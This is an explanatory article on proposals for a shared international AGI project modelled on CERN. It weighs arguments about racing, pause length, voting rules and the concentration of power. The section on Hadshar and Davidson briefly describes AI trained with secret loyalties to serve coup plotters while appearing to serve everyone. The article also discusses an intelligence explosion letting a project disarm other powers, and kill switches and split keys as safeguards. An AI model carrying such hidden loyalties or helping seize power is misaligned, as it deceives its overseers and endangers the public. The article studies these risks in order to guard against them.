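# Objections to a "CERN for AI": should the world build AGI in one shared project?

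## What do people mean by a "CERN for AI"?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international institution, modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in which several states would develop or study artificial intelligence together. People have used the phrase since 2017 for plans of very different sizes. In the most ambitious plans, the world would take the last steps to human-level AI in a single shared project, instead of companies and states competing as they do now. Critics reply that a shared project could speed up the technology or put too much power in one place. They also doubt that the strongest member would respect the project's independence, or that the states and companies it needs would join and stay. No such project exists, so both sides rely on argument, institutional designs and comparisons with older institutions.

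Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to do fundamental research on a scale that, as Chatham House notes, no single country could afford. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article by Hoos and Irgens, two board members of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attributes CERN's success to six features. A treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and ties its members to long-term funding. All the money is public, which keeps private interests out of decisions. Each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing council. The work is concentrated on one site, and scientists come for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions. CERN's founding convention adds two rules that matter for the comparison with AI. The laboratory does no work for military requirements, and it makes its results public.

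Those two rules were easier to accept in particle physics than they would be in AI. Seifert argues that American officials backed CERN partly because a large facility without test reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. His history is informal, and he calls it a patchwork of inferences, so the motive is uncertain. But CERN's members did share accelerators, and those that wanted bombs built them in their own national programs. A shared project to build human-level AI would put the dangerous technology inside the laboratory itself.

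CERN's founding countries had also fallen behind. Hoos and Irgens recall that Europe was losing its physicists to the United States and that no European state alone could match either superpower. Neither superpower was a founding member. CERN is therefore a closer precedent for lagging states pooling their resources than for a project that the leaders join.

### The technology and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Some developers define AGI differently. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that is better than humans at most economically valuable tasks. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and the best-known supporter of a CERN for AI, told Perrigo that his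 own test was scientific, and that an AGI might, for instance, arrive at general relativity from the information Einstein had.

Frontier AI means the most capable systems existing or in development at a given time. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the system, and anyone who copies them has the system. CERN's openness therefore does not suit model weights, because publishing them gives away the system itself, whereas a physics laboratory can publish a measurement without giving away its accelerator. Hassabis told Perrigo that developers should keep the weights of the most powerful models from the public, so that they can still withdraw a model if they find dangers after its release. A shared frontier project that followed this advice could publish some of its research but not its weights.

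Frontier AI companies compete with one another for customers and investment, and the United States and China compete through them. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. Most interest in a shared project comes from the wish to end or soften that race.

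### Four projects under one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", and found that their sponsors want quite different things. Some want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, or enough computing power to keep Europe competitive. Others want an international institute that tests models, or a joint effort to build frontier systems. The proposals can be sorted by purpose into four versions.

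The first is an exclusive project, which would build AGI itself while its members banned frontier development everywhere else. MAGIC, a proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, is one example. A design published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) is similar. It would put all frontier training runs in one facility and create a separate verification body, an agency that would inspect and monitor AI development elsewhere but build nothing itself, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. The design would be enforced through chip imports, with only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices able to accumulate large amounts of computing power. Such designs keep CERN's international membership and single site but give up much of its openness.

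A catch-up project starts behind the leading companies and competes with them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to spend €35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy AI with competitive computing power. In its proposal, *Building CERN for AI*, the member states keep control, as at CERN, but private money covers part of the cost, which CERN's rules would not allow.

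A safety research centre would study how to make advanced AI safe, and need not build the most capable systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" of this sort, which would bring together leading researchers and engineers, and compares it to CERN. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper treats the safety project as one of four separate institutions, alongside one that sets international standards and another that widens access to frontier AI, so the CERN-like body would have a fairly narrow job.

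The last version is shared computing for science. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* describes publicly owned infrastructure for AI research, which the European research network has promoted under this name since 2018. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network has also drawn on the analogy, as has the European Commission for a series of large supercomputers and a set of research grants. Hoos and Irgens protest that the Commission's plans have almost nothing in common with CERN. They are right by their six features, because the supercomputers are spread across a continent and have neither their own treaty nor a common site.

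Some plans fit more than one of these categories. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes one civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources and which becomes the leading developer. He leaves several choices open, including how the project would commercialise what it develops and the order of the steps. He warns that different choices may lead to very different outcomes, and he doubts whether he wants to keep using the term "CERN for AI". His doubt is reasonable, because an objection that defeats the case for an exclusive project may not apply to a computing centre for university scientists.

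The dispute about AGI concerns pooled projects, in which several states, and usually companies, contribute money, computing power and staff to a single development effort under shared control. Exclusive and catch-up projects are both pooled projects.

### What Hassabis has proposed

Hassabis matters to this debate because he led one of the companies that a shared project would have to absorb. His public statements describe more than one kind of institution. He has said that the world will at some point need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research across borders, which sounds like a safety research centre. He has also called for some equivalent of the IAEA. Together, the two would divide the work roughly as the Future of Life Institute's design does, with one body doing the research and another monitoring everyone else.

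In several interviews in 2025 he said more about the need for cooperation than about its form. In February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that any rules had to be international, but he offered no specific plan. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's declaration, and he compared the outlook with the world's record on climate. He told Perrigo that rival nations and companies might still cooperate at least on safety, since it was in everyone's interest. In June, according to AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), he told an audience in London that some form of international cooperation was essential but looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". None of these three reports has him mentioning a shared project.

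At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in the development of bigger models if every other large AI company in the world were willing. "I think so," he answered. He then described what he called his dream, in which the best minds in the world would collaborate in an international equivalent of CERN as AGI came close and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would take part as well as engineers. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis's proposal is closer to the exclusive version than to the others because the project would build AGI and he described it while answering a question about a pause. He did not say whether anyone would forbid frontier work outside it.

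Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use "unless the whole world agrees, at least on some kind of minimum ...". Wright commented, fairly, that Hassabis risked little by making the offer, since nobody expected the other companies to accept it soon. But the condition deserves attention, because agreeing on minimum standards, which Hassabis discussed next, would be much easier than agreeing to merge the world's leading laboratories.

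His essay of 14 July 2026 proposes a standards body that the United States would set up first. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmarks, and any model above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. If the situation were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body to be working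 before the end of the year.

Under this scheme, each company would go on building its own models with its own staff and computing power. Hassabis does not say whether the standards body would replace the shared project or prepare for it, and his essay doesn't mention CERN or joint development. Some passages suggest a first step. He calls the American body a starting point for shared international standards, and near the end he speaks of "bringing the best minds together", which echoes his remarks at Davos. But someone who had given up on a merger and settled for regulation could have written the same passages. Speed may be one attraction of the smaller plan, though he does not give it as a reason. By Seifert's count, CERN took almost four and a half years to go from the first public proposal to full ratification, and Hassabis puts AGI "only a few short years away".

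His later moves leave the question open. On 5 August 2026, he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a note to staff, included in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he said he wanted time for the big picture and for influencing what comes next. Within days he was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026).

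In September Hassabis became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, says the first publications cover economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing. James Manyika, a fellow director, told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis". Neither Curi nor Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports a plan for a shared project, and the institute's essays do not represent Google's official view. The Davos answer is the only one of these statements in which Hassabis describes building AGI together.

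### The case for pooling

Hassabis has never set out the full argument for a shared AGI project. A version pieced together from his remarks and other supporters' designs needs four premises.

1. Rivalry makes developers cut corners.
2. One project would have a lead.
3. It would spend that lead on safety.
4. Shared control would keep it honest.

For the first, the Centre for Future Generations reasons that competing states have an incentive to put speed before safety. Hassabis says much the same about both companies and states. His view carries some weight because he ran a laboratory in the race, but it is testimony, not measurement, and his company would gain if its rivals slowed down.

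The second premise depends on the length of a developer's lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival and so the longest it can pause without being overtaken. Suppose two companies at the front are one month apart and a third is eight months behind the first. The front company can pause for one month. If the first two merge, their nearest rival is the third company, and the merged project can pause for eight months. A ban on outside development would extend the lead further for as long as the ban held. A catch-up project would start without a lead and have to gain one.

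The argument needs the third premise because extra time improves safety only if the project uses it well. The project's managers would have to slow down near the end and spend the months they had gained on testing and safety research, even when they were close to completing an enormously valuable system. Hassabis assumes they would when he speaks of rigorous final steps. He believes that people can solve the technical problems if they give themselves "the time and space" to do it.

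CERN's constitution is supposed to support the fourth premise through its treaty and its council of delegates from every member. A company's promise can be more fragile. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis insisted on a clause that prohibited military use of DeepMind's technology. Perrigo reports that the protection disappeared over several corporate restructurings, and that Google now sells the systems to armed forces. Supporters of a treaty expect governments to hold one another to its terms more firmly. This can fail through capture, when one member, company or faction gains effective control of the project, or through defection, when a member runs a secret project of its own, leaves with the knowledge it has gained or seizes the shared assets.

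## Would pooling slow the race or speed it up?

A shared project would combine chips, engineers and trade secrets that rival developers now keep separate. Supporters want this to give the project a lead. It would also let the project build dangerous systems sooner than any member could alone, which is the acceleration objection. Two people who have drawn up detailed plans for a shared project agree that it would, but still defend the idea.

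### Earlier AGI in exchange for control

Brundage, who wrote his plan in late 2024 after leaving OpenAI, expects progress to speed up once members start building together. No company holds a majority of the relevant computing power, so a merged project could train much larger systems. The companies' discoveries also seem to overlap only partly, since new results from one often surprise the others. Finally, members could move computing power from safety research to capability work. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step in his plan if members are careless. He thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present course, though he gives little argument for that.

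The philosopher William MacAskill would deliberately speed up AGI development. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he describes as closer to work in progress, he proposes that a coalition of democracies including the United States pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He expects the larger runs to put the project decisively ahead and make companies want to work for it. "I would gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control," he writes. By control he mainly means the ability to stop and start.

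MacAskill wants the scale-up to begin fairly soon, because he expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and several times that would be very hard to fund. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental rules. If the project later collapsed, the extra factories and power plants would still be available to anyone who wanted to race.

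*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power doubles the pace. In Gan's formula, three times the research computing power cuts the 18 months to about twelve and a half, and ten times cuts them to about eight. These estimates depend on the square root assumption, and training runs are only part of research. But on these numbers, MacAskill's project would have to pause for five to ten months to finish no sooner than the racing companies would have.

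Brundage and MacAskill both reply that a clear leader can stop without being overtaken. Brundage calls this "breathing room" and adds that a small rival could not overcome a huge lead even by ignoring safety completely. MacAskill thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very fast. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, so a pause near the end would be worth the most.

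### Brundage's order of work

Brundage would guard against reckless acceleration mainly by having members work in a set order. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then raise capability well beyond human levels, and finally distribute the results. He argues that a project that pooled its trade secrets on the first day would probably lose them to thieves, and would be building systems that nobody had a plan to control.

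The security stage aims for the highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A system at that level could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Members would also try keeping technical secrets separate from one another, so that one person could not leak them all.

In the safety stage, companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses and use AI systems for large-scale safety research. They would also agree on milestones and on how much risk to accept, with advice from governments and the public. For example, Brundage asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable for the next tier of capability. Members would pool their computing power for frontier training only after this stage. The last stage could include remote access to the strongest system and published weights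 for weaker ones.

Little in the plan would hold members to this order. Brundage suggests two ways to get started. Members could take turns increasing their contributions, with one company committing 1 percent of its computing power, a second matching it, and the first then going to 3 percent. They could also sign conditional commitments, which bind each member only once enough others have signed. Both methods protect a member from joining alone, but neither stops members from turning to capability work early once they have joined.

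They would have reasons to do so. Brundage does not ask companies to stop improving their own models during the first two stages, so a rival could pull ahead while the project worked on security. He expects "soft pressure" to merge capability work during the safety stage, and he would let members commercialise some early results to keep political support.

Conditional commitments could do more than Brundage proposes. A treaty could have members hand over their trade secrets only after outside testers had tried and failed to break into the data centres. It could also withhold computing power for large training runs until an independent body had approved the safety plan. The project would then lack what it needed for the dangerous stage until it had finished the earlier ones. But a majority in a hurry could still vote to change the conditions.

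### What a pause would be worth

The figures in this table are invented, purely as an illustration. They concern some capability that would be dangerous without further safety work.

| Case | First developer arrives | Nearest rival arrives | Longest possible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months |
| Shared project | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Shared project, after a theft | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |

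Pooling lengthens the possible pause from two months to nine, because the merger removes the closest rival. If thieves pass the project's secrets to the closest rival still outside it, the pause shrinks to three months and ends in month 21, three months before the separate companies would have built the system.

Without a theft, the separate companies have until month 26 to make the system safe and the shared project has until month 27, so pooling adds only one month on the calendar. Whether it adds more than that depends on when safety research is most productive. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive however capable the models are, and that each month removes about 8 percent of the remaining danger. With these assumptions, the shared project is slightly safer than separate companies if there is no theft. After a theft, the shared project has five months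 less than the separate companies, and the remaining danger is about 50 percent higher than with separate companies.

Supporters can answer that researchers learn far more once they can study the dangerous system itself and use it for safety research. Nobody has measured how much more, but if supporters are right, nine months with the finished system are worth much more than two, and the calendar comparison leaves out most of the benefit.

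A merged project could also devote a larger share of its computing power to safety from the start. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling that share makes learning one and a half times as fast. At that rate, 21 months of research would teach the project more than 31 months at the ordinary rate, so it would have learned more than the separate companies even after the theft. The acceleration objection is therefore strongest against a project that merges to go faster without raising its safety share.

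### Rivals outside the project

Brundage concedes that the number and competence of outsiders would limit how much a shared project could slow down. He also warns that a member with its own secret project might vote for delay to catch up.

Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a CERN for AGI would not by itself remove competing companies or powerful countries' reasons to run national projects. A massive project would absorb a good part of the world's computing power and talent, but he doubts that any version feasible now would be big enough to have a commanding lead. Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill bases his design, did not prevent the Soviet Union from developing a rival system, Intersputnik.

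Bostrom also questions whether an international body could keep up with companies. A slower body would do little to accelerate the technology, but it would also have no lead to give it time for safety work. If supporters answer the acceleration objection by predicting a slow project, they therefore give up the lead as well, because the extra speed and the lead would come from the same pooled resources.

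He concludes that only a binding agreement among all capable states, covering state and private projects, would produce a monopoly. He seriously doubts that the political will for one exists. His own alternative, which relies on international shareholding, would also need such an agreement.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, base their design on such an agreement. Members would prohibit training runs outside the consortium above a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a tenth of the Centre for Future Generations' figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Cloud providers would block larger runs, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. Researchers inside the facility would start with systems about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make provably safe versions. If they could not,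 they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

In theory, MAGIC answers the acceleration objection, because a project with no rivals has no need to hurry. But the ban on rival projects would slow development whether or not the members also built AGI together. The joint project adds a reason to accept the ban by giving each signatory a share of the benefits.

A limit on computation also weakens as algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues admit this and would lower the limit over time. They might have to do so quickly. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations pointed out that GPT-4o mini seemed comparable to the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and cost 100 to 200 times less, although prices are only a rough guide to efficiency. MAGIC's own research could make the problem worse. If it found ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and those methods became public, other developers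 could use them to make the largest models much more capable. Bostrom's doubts are mainly about political feasibility, which the proposal leaves aside along with the specific rules for enforcing the ban.

### Would fewer competitors be safer?

If a complete ban can't be achieved and pooling only reduces the number of competitors, the standard model is the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

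When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the margin to 0.4 lowers the chance to 50 percent.

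With fewer teams, the gap between the top two is usually wider. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range, that gap averages a sixth of the range with five teams and a third with two. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* says only that extra teams and extra enmity "can" increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports that danger rises as teams learn more about one another, which is awkward for supporters who want the project to be transparent.

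The model supports pooling less than it first seems to. A merger of Western companies would remove some competitors, but it could also increase enmity if China saw it as a hostile bloc. In the model, doubling both the margin and the enmity leaves safety unchanged. The game is also static, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating it. It doesn't include when AGI arrives, so it cannot show whether earlier arrival cancels the benefit of fewer rivals.

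Gan's model does account for how long development takes. Three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, or in 69 if a common rule limits the share of computing power each may use for capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, that rule cuts it to about 4 percent. Requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, cuts it only to about 54 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's scenario and does not offer it as an estimate. The comparison still challenges the case for pooling, because the laboratories in this model slow down without merging.

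Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the same pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. A shared project would have a similar effect on its members, to the extent that they pooled their work, but not on outsiders. In the model, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

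### Starting from behind

A catch-up project adds a competitor, and in Gan's calibrated cases total risk rises with the number of laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that when several powers develop superintelligence, the least cautious may determine the outcome. A project that starts behind may also face more pressure to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind leads people to take more risks. Its participants often chose unsafe development in every version of the game, even when private risk was highest. People playing a game have no treaty or safety staff to restrain them, so this is weak evidence about institutions. But funders would create the same pressure if they judged a public project by how far it trailed the leaders.

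The cost of catching up has also risen. In its first report, from 2024, the Centre for Future Generations budgeted €31.5 billion over three years for its plan, including €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The Centre judged that this would make Europe's computing power competitive with that of the leading companies by 2026. Then the companies raised their spending. In January 2025, as the Centre noted, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $100 billion venture to build American data centres, though they had not yet secured the money. The European budget averages about €10.5 billion a year, less than a sixth of Microsoft's for 2025. Much of the companies' money pays for serving customers, so the gap in research spending is probably smaller, but the plan may no longer be enough to match their computing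 power.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a plan from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers pool their computing power, data and researchers. They project that in 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion and a leading training run about $7 billion, which a coalition could afford. They warn that these projections are unreliable and cite other forecasts several times higher. They expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That October, by the data they use, the United States had almost 14 times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. They think the partners could reach the frontier within a few years but would probably need significantly more investment to stay there.

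Their figures on talent make the plan look better than it is. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in those countries but now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move.

Both groups still have reasons to want another developer. The Centre for Future Generations advises Europe to fund three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically proven limits, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. It would reserve at least a quarter of all resources for foundational research. It argues that private companies mostly copy one another, so their approaches may share the same weaknesses. If Europe found a safer method, everyone could use it. This benefit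 is the best safety argument for a catch-up project, and Gan's model leaves it out because it holds safety effort fixed. The same benefit is also an argument for a well-equipped safety research centre that competes with nobody. The Centre for Future Generations would answer that good researchers go where the computing power is, and that any promising method will need a lot of it.

The Centre also hopes its safety rules would set an example and start a "race to the top". Abecassis and colleagues expect competition for researchers who want to work on responsible projects to have a similar effect. Gan's result about a single restrained laboratory suggests the example would have a limited effect on the race's speed, although it might spread better safety practices.

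The case for independence depends less on reaching the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without their own advanced AI must choose between relying on foreign systems, which the supplier can restrict or cut off, and falling behind economically and militarily. A system somewhat behind the best would still give members a guaranteed supply and more weight in negotiations. That is a good reason for middle powers to build together, but it gives the leading companies no reason to slow down. The Centre's fallback plan could even help them go faster, because if Europe fell too far behind to compete, it could recover much of its money by renting its chips to private companies.

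## Who would control the shared project?

A long lead could let a shared project pause without a rival overtaking it, but it might also leave nobody outside able to stop the project. The concentration objection is that an exclusive project would remove rival developers, who check one another because each employs people who can recognise a dangerous or dishonest system and who gain by exposing a competitor's. Whoever controlled the remaining project would then control the most powerful technology in existence, with no comparable organisation to correct or resist them. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a catch-up project, since that adds a developer.

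Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a shared project could in effect become a world government. By default, the project's governing board would decide which instructions and values the AGI follows. If AI systems then took over AI research and improved very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the board might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power. Forethought calls this speculative but plausible. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the whole idea of a shared project, because he now thinks a mild explosion is more likely than he did before. He writes this in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his plan. If the transition were slower, a monopoly would be less dangerous but also less useful.

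The state hosting the data centres could take over the shared project. Insiders, such as the managers or a faction in a member government, could also seize it. Even if everyone acted in good faith, they could make a serious technical or moral error, with no independent project to expose it.

### Hadshar and Davidson's case against one project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the most developed version of the objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note. They ask what would change if all Western AGI development became a single project, which they expect would work closely with the US government.

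The merged project would have more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose its malpractice. As a monopoly, it could also keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell better products quickly and cheaply to keep their customers. Finally, the president's attention is limited, so a single project would be more closely tied to the White House than several companies could be.

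A single shared project would make a coup easier. People planning one would want much better AI than anyone else has, and a monopoly could give it to them. They might also train the AI to have secret loyalties, so that it served them while appearing to serve everyone. These loyalties would be harder to discover with fewer independent experts.

A single project could guard against this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, opening its risk analyses to outsiders, and accepting a ban on political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company that hoards its best models loses business to its rivals, but a monopoly could hoard them just by changing its policy. They ask what would stop the project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

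They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", but stress how unsure they are. They think it matters more whether either arrangement is done well or badly than whether there is one project or several. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their own estimates. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent, and they think regulation could limit the race between Western companies fairly well. A reader who put that risk at 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still want one project.

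Part of their case is weaker if several governments share control, because the project would be less closely tied to the White House. The loss of rivals and the temptation to hoard would remain.

### Spreading the decisions

Brundage answers that where AI capabilities are located is a separate question from who decides how to use them. He aims for "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities", and cites CERN and electricity companies as precedents. Power companies tend towards monopoly, so governments require them to serve everyone.

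He suggests that governments and the public help write the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. Larger decisions would need approval from more parties, much as American states must ratify changes to the constitution. Some decisions could go to people chosen by lot, who would have no stake beyond wanting humanity to do well. He also wants the world to know who can alter the AI's goals, and staff to expose any false statement by the leaders, who would lose their jobs if necessary.

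Brundage admits that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse, and that attempts to centralize capability while sharing control sometimes fail. But he thinks the danger from cutting corners on safety is serious enough to justify trying.

Brundage's comparison with electricity is weaker than he suggests. Governments can regulate a power company because they have courts and police and the company has no means of overpowering them, but an AGI project might have the means. People chosen by lot would also depend on the project's staff for information. Brundage's mechanisms specify who should decide, but they would still need a way to make the project obey.

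### The votes in MacAskill's treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published as an appendix to his plan, lists nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train very large models without permission and don't attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies and individuals can't vote.

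A simple majority settles most matters, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AGI, limiting what values it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. Nothing passes without the United States, because everyone else together has at most 48 percent of the votes. The nine founders together have 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds they need for a major decision.

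That count includes all 100 points of equity in the total. MacAskill does not say whether non-voting equity should count, and the answer changes the result.

| What counts towards the total | Points counted | US share | Further points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, with or without votes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Voting equity, if countries buy all 23 points and the 10 reserved points carry no votes | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
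| Voting equity, if companies buy all 23 points and the 10 reserved points carry votes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Voting equity, if only the founders vote | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Whether the allies have a veto over major decisions depends on how lawyers read one clause. If fewer than 78 points carry votes, as would be the case before anyone had bought the 23 points, the United States alone has more than two thirds of the vote and the allies have no veto. But if all equity counts and only the founders vote, their margin is so thin that almost any founder could block a major decision.

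The separate rule about founders would prevent the worst of this. Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five others to agree, however the equity was counted. MacAskill includes this rule in his main text but leaves it out of the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, and he warns that the specifics are almost certainly off. But without the rule, the United States could in some of these cases amend the treaty alone.

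Two gaps remain even with the rule restored. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. The treaty also makes "when to deploy a model" a major decision without defining deployment. If deployment means only public release, the United States could use its ordinary majority to have a new model do AI research inside the project, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

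MacAskill trusts a coalition of democracies partly because the typical democratic leader does not want to be a dictator, and because each member would demand protection from the others. The first reason would be stronger if each country had one vote, because under his proposed voting weights, ordinary decisions depend on whoever is the American president. He accepts those weights because he doubts the United States would join with less influence.

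### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that MacAskill took as his model, had 19 founding members in 1964, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and many European states. They voted in proportion to their expected use of the network. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a legal note, lists the original shares as 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 percent. It adds that a cap on the votes of later members kept that share above half, so the United States always had a veto.

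Intelsat's rule for important decisions was better than MacAskill's. Its founding agreement (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) listed 14 kinds of decision that needed a total at least 12.5 votes above the largest member's own. Because the threshold rose and fell with the largest member's share, the United States could never pass these decisions alone, however the shares changed.

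To prevent deadlock, the agreement also lowered the requirement to 8.5 extra votes after 60 days for some decisions on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could not block such a decision indefinitely. Britain's 8.4 votes were not enough alone. MacAskill could borrow this rule by requiring the American votes plus eight points from other founders for major decisions. The United States would then need more than half of its allies' 15 points, no matter how much equity companies bought.

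Forethought reports that, in practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to take management away from Comsat, the American company that had run the system. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for speed and early control.

MacAskill's treaty is also temporary, and members would replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the American lead in satellites was always going to shrink, whereas AGI might make the leading state stronger every month. The United States would hold its majority in the years when that mattered most, and might have no reason to give it up afterwards. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. Intelsat did not face this problem,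 because a communications satellite gave its owner no means of overpowering the other members.

### Switches, keys and territory

A host country could ignore the votes, so MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could read the weights.

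He suggests a standard technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing, in which the project hides the key as one value on a random curve and gives each founder a different point. To require six founders, the project uses a polynomial of degree five, because any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. Five founders who pool their points learn nothing about the key, because those points fit every possible key equally well.

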